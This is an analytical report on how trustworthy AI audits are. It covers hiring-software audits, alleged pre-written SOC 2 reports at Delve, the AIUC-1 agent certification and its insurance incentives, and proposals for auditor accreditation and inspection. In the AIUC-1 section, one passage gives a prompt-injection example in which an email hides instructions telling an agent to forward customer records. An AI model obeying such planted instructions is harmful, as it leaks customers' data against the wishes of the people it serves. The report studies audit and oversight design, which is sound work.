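The 38% figure needs careful handling because a tool counted if it merely mentioned a criticised method. An Indian policy paper was counted for referring briefly to SHAP and LIME. An American government framework was counted because it cites AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance, and one algorithm in that package draws on research that used the 0.8 threshold. Singapore's AI Verify is a clearer case because it is working software with SHAP built in. With only 18 tools, reclassifying one changes the share by more than five percentage points. Even so, official bodies were passing on methods that specialists had already criticised in print, and a buyer would probably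 take an official body's name as a sign of quality.

VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* noted that some of the methods came from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also develop many of the AI systems that people measure with these methods.

### Two early audits of hiring software

Pymetrics, an American company, sold games that job applicants played and software that scored the applicants. It paid for an audit by computer scientists at Northeastern University, who published the results in 2021 with several Pymetrics employees as co-authors. They called it a cooperative audit, and the company helped frame the questions. The main question was whether the software screened Pymetrics' models for compliance with the four-fifths rule, as the company said it did. The auditors examined the source code and concluded that it did.

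The researchers inspected the product and published their methods, so this audit was much more than paperwork. Sceptics object to what it tested. The researchers used the client's own definition of fairness as the pass mark, and they did not test whether the games could identify people who would be good at the job, which an auditor free to choose the questions might well have tested first.

HireVue sold software that assessed recorded video interviews, and critics objected above all to its analysis of applicants' faces. The company hired ORCAA, an audit consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and in January 2021 announced a favourable result. People could read the audit only if they accepted HireVue's terms on how they could use it, and those who refused could see only the announcement. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and wrote that the auditors had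 looked at one narrow use of the software and had not examined the facial analysis.

Both companies allowed outside audits before New York City made bias audits of hiring software compulsory, when most of their competitors did not. Their willingness makes the cases more worrying, if anything, because reluctant clients have more reason to choose easy questions for an audit.

### The accusations against Delve

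In March, a pseudonymous customer of the American start-up Delve made a far more serious accusation in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026). The company's software helps other companies obtain security and privacy reports. The most common is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Most American technology companies need one to sell to large customers. Professional rules require the accountants to design their own tests, weigh the evidence and reach their own conclusions.

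deepdelver alleges that Delve wrote the tests and the auditors' conclusions in advance, and that audit firms then signed them. The evidence includes reports that became available through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. By the accusers' count, 493 of the 494 reports they examined were nearly identical. Customers could allegedly adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, along with ten standard risks and three invented security incidents. Delve also provided a public page listing each customer's protections, which was complete before the customer had done any work. The writer's own company advertised a penetration test there (an authorised attempt to break in), but had only run an automated scan.

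According to deepdelver, Delve denied everything when customers asked about the leak, and blamed jealous competitors. All of these allegations come from one side. Near-identical wording proves little by itself, because auditors use templates and many young software companies have similar controls. But conclusions written before anyone looked at the evidence would be much harder to defend.

The most telling passages are about the customer. The writer admits that their company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. People seldom invent admissions that embarrass their own employer, so this part is easier to believe than most. The writer also says that Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000, with a second certification and 200 hours of penetration testing included, once the company seemed ready to go to a competitor. A buyer who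 cared about thoroughness might have wondered what work that price could pay for, but the company wanted to get the job over with.

These were mostly security audits, so the affair is not evidence that anyone has faked an AI audit, but some of its lessons apply to AI audits. SOC 2 auditors have a professional body and written rules on independence, and if the allegations are true, those rules did not protect customers. AI auditors mostly have no equivalent. AI governance reviews also rely on the same kinds of evidence, such as policies, minutes and risk assessments, which a vendor can write in advance for every client. Tests that run the model are harder to fake in this way.

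### Whether paperwork can change behaviour

Defenders of documented processes reply that such processes can change what people do, especially when something depends on the document. Kaye and Dixon describe three approval points for algorithms used at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. Staff cannot move an algorithm from peer review to deployment until someone has signed off on how they dealt with the risks. Under Chilean guidance for public bodies that buy AI, the buyer, not the vendor, should choose the measure of fairness. A similar rule would have answered the main objection to the Pymetrics audit. However, both examples describe procedures on paper and do not show whether a New Zealand official has ever refused to sign.

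Preparing the documents can also be useful in itself. A developer that has to record the age and sex of its test applicants may notice that hardly any were women over 50. Even at deepdelver's company, each employee spent about two hours on tasks that included security training and checking laptop settings, and some of this presumably made the company safer. But the company still got its approval under the American law on health records even though a few of the laptops could not encrypt their disks.

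The disagreement is largely about whether failing an audit has consequences. An approval step works if the person in charge of it sometimes refuses approval. Sceptics think an auditor who depends on the client for the next contract will rarely refuse, and researchers have tested this claim by changing how auditors are paid.

### Audits that nobody commissioned

Many sceptics place more trust in audits by journalists, academics and campaigners, whom the company neither pays nor selects. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises the industry, considers such audits crucial in building public pressure over harm from AI.

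The best evidence that audits work comes from facial analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. None of the companies had commissioned the audit. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the three companies' error rates for that group had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had tested earlier, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Without earlier results for those two, the comparison cannot prove that publicity caused the improvement, but that is a reasonable reading.

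Auditors who work from outside also avoid some of the bargaining over access. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access "can actually be a trap" because the view from inside is limited. The journalist added that a system's outputs are what affect people's lives. Companies control much of the official access. For-profit firms built three-quarters of the tools in the catalogue that give auditors controlled access to data or models, but only 19% of those for collecting data independently.

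Independent auditors face other obstacles. The programs they use to gather data from websites break constantly, and American auditors worry that the federal anti-hacking law could make them criminally liable for violating a site's terms of service. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that volunteers had donated. Facebook first implied that a Federal Trade Commission privacy order required this, but backed down on that point after the commission called it inaccurate.

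Outside auditors' conclusions can also be as contestable as anyone else's. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It found that among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were broadly correct, so the dispute was about which kind of fairness mattered, much as it was between the two auditors of the CV-ranking software.

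Access is the larger obstacle. Researchers could send photographs to the facial analysis companies over the internet, and ProPublica could get court records. The CV-ranking software runs inside employers' own hiring systems, and a rejected applicant may not know it exists. Outsiders will usually need permission from the developer or one of its customers to test it.

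## The view that buyers, insurers and private standards will keep quality up

Optimists about the market rely on the bargaining power of large buyers. A developer is most likely to let outsiders test its software while a large customer is still deciding whether to buy it. A bank that buys AI systems from dozens of vendors a year can also compare their audit reports with what went wrong later, whereas an employer that buys CV-ranking software once may never learn which audits to trust. If the bank stops accepting one audit firm's reports, that firm will lose clients, and this risk should make auditors more careful.

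Insurers pay for failures and see more of them than any single bank does. According to LawAI, a research institute, they can influence clients by making a safety standard a condition of cover, charging careful companies less, auditing policyholders, and refusing claims from those that break the terms. An insurer that relies on a lenient audit will charge too little and lose money, so it has a reason to prefer a strict one.

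In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare the risks of AI with fires in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where they say fire insurance solved the problem by rewarding safer building. But Franklin had organised a volunteer fire company 16 years before he helped found an insurer, so insurance is unlikely to deserve all the credit. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and Trout consults for it, so all three have a commercial interest in the argument.

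Optimists also think that private standards can keep up with the technology better than laws can. For example, British ESG raters will not need authorisation until 2028, whereas a private body can revise its standard soon after attackers find a new way to fool an AI system. But it can loosen the standard just as quickly if paying customers complain.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC, a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. These agents carry out tasks on their own, such as reading a customer's complaint and issuing a refund. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Some controls concern attacks that older standards do not cover. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in text the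 agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward customer records.

The steps below come from Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide by the first audit firm that AIUC authorised:

1. The vendor decides which of its agents to certify, typically starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identify gaps.
3. AIUC's staff help the vendor to close the gaps.
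4. AIUC attacks the agent in realistic ways and looks for invented answers, leaked data, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools.
5. The audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

Most organisations finish in four to eight weeks, and AIUC then issues a certificate that lasts 12 months. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says the certificate stays valid only with technical testing at least every three months. Quarterly testing is an advantage over a yearly audit because a vendor may change the model behind its agent several times a year. Zeltser still advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

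Tests that run the agent partly answer the complaint that audits only check paperwork. KPMG (2026), one of the four largest accounting firms, had one of its own AI products certified in August after more than 900 technical tests, although that number tells a buyer little without the pass mark. Some controls may need only a document. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists, as one example, a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks. This wording may be innocent, since many vendors build agents on another company's model and can only describe the guardrails that company installed.

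The standard also does not define "AI agent", so a vendor has much freedom over what to certify. It could get a certificate for a simple agent that answers questions and sell a different agent that moves money. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, announced that it would add AIUC-1 to its public registry of providers. A buyer can use the registry to confirm that a certificate exists, but still has to ask which agent, tools and data it covers.

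### The joint offering with SOC 2

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, which governs SOC 2. They describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The certification combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to the Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). SOC 2 covers a company's general controls, such as who can log in to its systems, and AIUC-1 covers a particular agent. A customer has good reason to want both, because an agent's resistance to attack does little to protect the customer if former employees can still open the vendor's database.

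Buyers already know SOC 2, which should help the new certificate spread. But the accusations against Delve concerned SOC 2 reports, so buyers' familiarity with the standard does not guarantee careful work. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Early buyers of the joint review may therefore soon hold reports based on outdated criteria.

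The organisations involved gain in different ways:

| Organisation | What it does | How it gains |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Writes AIUC-1, accredits auditors, tests agents, issues certificates and sells insurance | Commission on the insurance and, presumably, fees for the other work |
| AIUC-1 audit firms | Review evidence and write reports | Fees from the vendors that choose them |
| AICPA | Governs SOC 2 | More demand for its members' work |
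| Accounting firms | Carry out SOC 2 examinations | Fees from the companies they examine |
| AIUC's partner insurer | Pays claims | Premiums |

Vendors can already choose between several auditors. The accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation from AIUC, and BSI, a large British standards and certification company, advertises AIUC audits in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2.

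Schellman says it has no conflict of interest because it only assesses and never advises. AIUC, however, helps vendors fix their weaknesses and then tests the results. It also accredits the firms that audit against its own standard, whereas certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 can get accreditation from an outside body. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that combining all these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step.

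### How much AIUC has at stake

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business keeps them honest, because AIUC would bear losses on certified agents directly. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security company Mindgard, describes a weaker financial link, in which AIUC does not carry the full risk itself. It earns commission on a partner insurer's policies, plus contingent commission, a bonus that usually depends on claims staying low.

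Suppose AIUC sells policies with total premiums of $10 million and earns a 15% commission, plus a 5% bonus in a good year. If certified agents cause $20 million of claims, the insurer pays them, while AIUC loses a $500,000 bonus and keeps its $1.5 million commission. These terms are invented, and the real ones may be harsher. The insurer could also end the partnership after such a year, which would hurt AIUC much more than losing the bonus. AIUC has a reason to avoid bad certificates, but a much smaller one than a company that pays the claims itself would have. If a vendor takes the certificate without the insurance, no insurer has money at stake.

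### Whether insurers can tell good audits from bad

Even an insurer that carries all the risk needs data to learn which audits to trust. Suppose 1% of agents with a strict audit lead to a serious claim each year, against 2% of agents with a lenient one. An insurer that covers 200 of each should expect two claims from the strictly audited agents and four from the others, but there is roughly a one in four chance that the leniently audited agents will produce no more claims than the strictly audited ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the insurer would need to cover about 2,300 agents of each kind for a year, and by the end of that year many of them would be running on newer models.

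That calculation also assumes that agents fail independently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the British research organisation GovAI, warns that many insured agents depend on a few model providers, so one fault could cause losses across all those agents. An insurer might then receive hundreds of claims but learn about only that one fault.

Insurers have nothing close to this much data. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that data on the frequency and size of AI losses are missing. GovAI finds that insurers have largely failed to price the risk from AI agents into their existing policies, while more of them are excluding AI from cover. According to Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, dedicated AI policies are becoming more common, but much of the exposure is still spread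 across cyber, professional liability and other policies. This makes it harder to collect the claims in one place.

The figures may improve quickly. In August, *Insurance moves* (Bolivar, 2026) reported that one in five policyholders had already filed an AI-related claim. How useful these claims are for judging audits depends largely on what counts as "AI-related", since a claim over an employee's careless use of a chatbot would not be evidence of audit quality.

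Insurers could also learn from tests before any claims arrive, since they can attack an agent thousands of times before it has customers. Tests can show how often an agent fails, but not what the failures will cost after litigation. GovAI thinks insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry works together on data and standards. One precedent it cites is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied settled malpractice claims to find out what had harmed patients. The industry has yet to build most of the shared data and standards it needs for AI, so insurers are poorly placed to police auditors today.

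### Who can sue a careless auditor

Liability insurance covers only what the law makes the policyholder pay. A woman who never learns that CV-ranking software marked her down will not sue, so her loss costs the insurer nothing. The law on who can sue whom therefore affects how much insurers care about each kind of failure.

Auditors could also take more care if the people who relied on their reports could sue them. Courts have been reluctant to allow this for financial audits. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who had relied on a company's audited accounts could not sue the auditors for negligence, though it might sue for fraud. The judges feared that one careless mistake could expose accountants to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors generally owe no duty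 of care to investors who buy its shares in reliance on the audit. Under American securities law, however, buyers in a public share offering can sue the auditor over false accounts, and the auditor has to show that it investigated reasonably.

Someone who relies on an AI audit usually has no such statute to use. The developer has a contract with the auditor and could sue over poor work, but has little reason to complain if its system passes. The employer and the job applicant are more likely to suffer from a lenient audit, but they have weaker claims or none.

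Legislators could change this, although a court would still have to decide what a competent AI audit looks like. Without an accepted standard, a lenient auditor can probably find an expert who would have run the same tests. A published standard such as AIUC-1 could help claimants by giving the court something to compare the audit with. Heavy liability might also lead auditors to test only what they can defend in court, fill their reports with disclaimers or leave the market.

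AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five private certifiers. Their certificates would give companies some protection in court, but not complete immunity. This gives developers another reason to look for the most lenient of the five. The essay recommends compulsory insurance for developers instead. Insurers could then decide which audits to accept, but they would still need the missing data to decide well.

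### Where reputation works and where it fails

Buyers who can't easily sue can still take their business elsewhere. Enriques, Romano and Tuch (2025), in *Sustainability Assurance*, doubt that this threat is enough to discipline the firms that check companies' sustainability reports. Investors may not want to know that an assurance is false, because knowing would spoil the "warm glow" of a green investment. Those who do want to know often lack the expertise to check. And investors lose no money by believing a false claim about harm to other people if that harm won't affect the company's finances. The paper concludes that reputation constrains an assurer more when users can verify its work and when its mistakes cost them money. This conclusion is based on reasoning about incentives, not on a count of false assurances.

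Because of the same two conditions, the market will probably discipline some AI audits much better than others. If an agent leaks a bank's customer records, the bank will probably find out and will have to pay for the clean-up. It will remember who certified the agent. If CV-ranking software rejects good female applicants, the employer may never notice, and the women bear most of the loss. The optimists' case is therefore fairly strong for security and reliability, which feature heavily in AIUC-1, and weak for fairness unless lawsuits or regulators make the employer pay.

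The warm glow probably matters less in business, since few managers buy software to feel good about doing so. But a manager who needs a certificate on file before signing a contract also has a reason not to examine the certificate closely.

### When disagreement is useful

Buyers who judge auditors by whether they agree with each other may punish the wrong ones. *The Market for ESG Ratings* (Azarmsa and Shapiro, 2026) uses a mathematical model of two competing raters to show that investors can learn most when the raters disagree most.

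In the model, an investor who cares about financial return and two unrelated categories of ESG performance, such as climate and labour, decides whether to fund a project. The investor will not invest without some information about the ESG categories. The project is either good or bad in each category. The raters choose how to divide their effort between the categories and then sell their ratings to the investor. They never rate a bad category as good, but they can fail to recognise a good one, and more effort makes this less likely. They report truthfully and give a separate rating for each category.

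Suppose, for illustration, that a rater recognises a good category 80% of the time if it studies nothing else, and 40% of the time if it splits its effort. If the project is good in both categories and the raters make their mistakes independently:

- Two specialists, one for each category, confirm that both are good 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).
- Two generalists have a 64% chance of recognising any one category between them (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so they confirm both only 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64).

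The specialists' ratings are uncorrelated because performance in one category is independent of performance in the other. Anyone who judged this market by how much raters agree would choose the generalists, even though they give the investor less information.

Competition can still push raters to generalise. An investor who needs good news in both categories has no use for a climate specialist alone, while a single generalist would confirm both categories 16% of the time, which strengthens the generalist's position in price negotiations. Both raters generalise when the investor cares strongly about both categories. They specialise when the investor cares less about ESG performance or needs good news in only one category. In intermediate cases, either outcome is possible.

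Greenwashing makes raters more likely to generalise. When companies manipulate their data, ratings become less informative, and investors who suspect manipulation want good ratings in several categories before they invest. Specialists then find it harder to sell their ratings alone. If greenwashing is widespread enough, generalising is the only stable outcome, so investors get less information when they most need it.

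Azarmsa and Shapiro say that disagreement between raters can be good, but that it can also come from noisy measurement. They suggest that the differences in scope Berg and colleagues found could reflect useful specialisation. They advise regulators to require transparency about what a rating measures, but not to push raters towards a common scope or method.

The model fits AI audits less well because, in it, raters tell the truth and investors pay them. A developer that pays for its own audit could hire the firm that specialises in whatever its system does best and show customers only that report. Specialisation helps a buyer who sees all the reports, such as a bank that requires a security audit from one firm and a fairness audit from another. It doesn't help when two firms claim to have tested the same property and reach opposite verdicts.

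### The plan for an industry standards body

The leading AI companies want more common ground than that model recommends. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would test the most advanced models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

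Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an AI standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By 28 September the plan was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

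A test before release matters little if a company can ignore the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Bogen wants companies to have a duty to fix the faults that testers find, and a way for affected outsiders to learn of failed tests.

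FINRA can enforce its rules because American law requires most brokers to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI company could leave a voluntary body after a bad result, and Meta might never join. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Unless the new authority opens within weeks, developers will have to choose auditors before it has written any standards. Three bills now before Congress or in draft would instead put a new federal regulator in charge of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

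## The view that auditors need accreditation and public inspection

The bills in Congress would have public officials evaluate the most advanced AI systems. Another proposal would leave most audits to private firms, overseen by a body that would decide who may audit, check samples of their work and expel those who do it badly. Its supporters point out that buyers cannot judge an audit. An inspector with legal powers can do better by opening the auditor's files, finding out what the client withheld and rerunning the tests.

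### Proposals for a body above the auditors

Many other industries already check their auditors in some way. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 American audit systems for products and services including organic food, toys and nursing homes. In six of them, the audited company chooses and pays an outside auditor, as most AI developers do. All six require that auditor to be accredited, but most AI auditors face no such requirement.

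Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. It would set the scope and standards of audits, perhaps vet auditors before they get access to a company's systems, and discipline those who break the rules. It could also make companies change auditors regularly and stop auditors from selling them other services. They also want a national system for reporting harm from algorithms and a register of audit reports, or at least summaries of them. An inspector could use both to find systems that passed an audit and then attracted complaints, and reopen those audits. Complaints about American nursing homes predict how the homes do at later inspections. But rejected job applicants often don't know that software marked them down, so an inspector who relied on complaints alone would miss many bad audits.

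The evidence for training auditors is better than the evidence for licensing them. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and more consistent. But several studies found that changing the requirements for the state licences American accountants need to practise had no meaningful effect on quality, and another found no benefit to patients from stricter licensing of dentists. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation through a professional organisation, and would open it to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

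Some audits may be too important to leave to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine high-risk audit regimes and finds that public bodies do more of the work themselves where a failure could badly harm outsiders, where the information is sensitive and where checking a company's claims is expensive. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only judge the auditors. For the most advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require looking inside the model. Private firms could do most governance and security audits under public oversight. Even then, they think the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees.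 The study describes how industries divide the work but did not measure how well the audits turned out, so it is weak evidence that the division is right.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to companies whose AI is no more than a year behind the best. They model the oversight body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. The AI version would be a non-profit that could accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Several governments could appoint board members, and people from outside AI and auditing would hold a significant share of the seats, to make it harder for one government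 or industry to capture the body.

The more original part of the proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors would state the level in their reports so that readers know how much to trust the conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability in that system | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
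| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal records, staff interviews | The company followed its stated safety procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
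| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections by separate teams | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. As of January 2026, auditors had piloted only level 1. They expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of that year and thought levels 3 and 4 might be feasible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

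The step from level 1 to level 2 probably matters most for now. At level 1 the auditor largely takes the company's word for how it works, while at level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. Even a correct finding can mislead someone who applies it to the whole company. A developer might submit its safest product while its staff use a riskier model internally, or give the audited model new tools a week after the audit ends.

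A similar scale would help with much simpler systems. An employer would learn more from being told that the auditor relied on the developer's own test results than from seeing a kitemark. But a lenient auditor could overstate the level, so somebody would have to check that too. The paper's nearly 50 authors include staff of organisations that could expect work from such audits, among them AIUC and the AI testing groups METR and Apollo Research. The scale may still be good, but this possible conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the recommendation that every frontier developer commission an audit.

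### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Accreditation already exists for one kind of AI audit, the certification of management systems. The audited company follows ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, which requires it to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls, check how they perform and correct what goes wrong. The company decides which parts of its business to include and may omit controls on the standard's list if it can justify doing so.

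The certifier follows a different standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO/IEC (2025) first published in July 2025, 19 months after the standard it supports. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements on technical competence in AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of any management system. The older standard covers impartiality and forbids certifiers to sell consultancy on management systems.

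Accreditors then check the certifier. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements. India's accreditor, NABCB, begins with a form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier lists its own documents and fills in one column of a checklist, and the assessors complete the rest. Assessors also observe certifiers' audits, as UKAS was doing in Britain, the United States, China and India in 2025.

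A certificate therefore has two layers of checking behind it, and both concern procedures. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a maker of biometric door locks whose certificate covers the AI in several of its product lines. The auditors examined its policies, lines of responsibility, risk controls and oversight. A hospital that wants to know how often the lock admits the wrong person, or whether it fails more often for people with darker skin, needs a separate test.

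The developer of the CV-ranking software could also get a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on the gap between men and women, so software with a ratio of 0.6 could come from a properly certified company that had recorded the risk, accepted it and followed its own procedure. The certificate still has some value because an outsider has confirmed that the company assesses the risks of its AI and that named people are responsible for them, which an employer could not easily find out alone.

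Few certifiers have accreditation so far. In November 2025, almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, BSI announced that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited for the standard (BSI, 2025). UKAS had said in September that seven certifiers were nearing completion and 12 more were progressing. One of the seven, ISOQAR, had its accreditation by March 2026 (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026), and LRQA now has one too. UKAS has since ended its pilot and handles applications as routine work.

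In the United States, ANAB accredited BSI (2026) in March and ControlCase in August. Bureau Veritas (2026) reports in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* that the Italian body Accredia accredited it. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had approved four certifiers by September. These announcements name only six different firms, but the number of accredited firms is almost certainly higher, because the announcements cover only a handful of accreditors and the firms that advertised.

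European standards may eventually cover products more fully, because the EU AI Act regulates individual AI systems. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment that October, but it also mainly concerns the developer's procedures. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the act it covers. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not give companies this presumption. At the end of 2025, the Commission had not yet cited any standards for the act.

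### Why Britain started with people

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance:

| Route | What someone checks | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Whether an individual has the right skills | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | Suitable training is scarce |
| Certification of audit processes | Whether a method, such as a bias test, meets a standard | Providers' services become more consistent | Slow, costly and hard to update |
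| Accreditation of firms | Whether a provider is competent and impartial | Clients can look up accredited firms | Few standards exist to accredit firms against |

It chose to start with people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Providers often combine several methods for a single client, so certifying each method would be complicated, and a certificate might suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not. The exercise did not cover certification of AI products.

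The first route, certifying auditors, also lacks groundwork. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors need to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Providers mostly train their own staff because outside courses are expensive and teach little that auditors can use. The government plans to work out what skills auditors need before anyone certifies them.

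That work belongs to a consortium that the government launched in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium's tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and competencies, and a map of the information that auditors need from clients. In September, techUK's *One year on* described all three as under way. techUK expects AI auditing to be the first specialism that a later scheme certifies.

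Private certification has moved faster. In August, PECB (2026) became the first organisation accredited by UKAS to certify people who set up and audit AI management systems. But auditing a management system takes different skills from testing a model, so an employer should not take the new certificate as proof that someone can test models.

Certifying auditors should reduce the number who are incompetent. It does less to stop those who knowingly pass a client's faulty software. A professional body can expel them, but only after someone discovers what they did, and the consortium's announced tasks do not include inspecting finished audits.

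### How inspectors check financial auditors

The PCAOB conducts yearly inspections of every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose a sample of audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and usually concentrate on the hardest parts of each. They read the auditor's working papers, question the team and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. The board then publishes a report on the firm, but keeps any criticisms of the firm's internal quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

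In 2024 inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 39% of the financial audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the rate fell from 26% to 20%. In these deficient audits, the auditor had no adequate basis for approving the company's accounts, though the accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. Even so, a 20% rate at large, experienced firms is striking after two decades of inspection. Nobody can produce a comparable deficiency rate for AI audits.

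The best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect these auditors on their territory, and Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared them with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their reported profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes it less likely that national differences explain the result. However, these are indirect signs of quality, and an auditor can also issue too many warnings.

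Later work also supports inspection. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that when inspectors had criticised a firm's audits of internal controls more often, the firm went on to give adverse opinions to more clients whose accounts contained errors. Buyers seem to have played little part in this, since Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found no sign that companies used the inspection reports as a guide when choosing an auditor. Inspection may therefore work mainly because auditors fear the inspector, which is encouraging for a market whose buyers cannot judge quality.

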